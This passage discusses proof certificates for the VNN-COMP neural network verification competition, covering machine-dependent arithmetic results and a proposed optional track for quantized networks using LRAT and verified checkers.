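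Machines can give different results for the same counterexample, a problem that Wu (2025) also raises in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*. A proof about real arithmetic wouldn't settle which result is correct. The competition would first have to specify which arithmetic the proof should be about.

The lack of a shared proof format is a weaker objection. The SAT Competition didn't have one at first either, and VNN-COMP could start with an optional track. Quantized networks would suit such a track well, because their integer arithmetic gives the same result on every machine that follows the same rounding and overflow rules. Entrants could use LRAT and existing verified checkers, so the organisers would mainly need to agree on how to translate networks into clauses.
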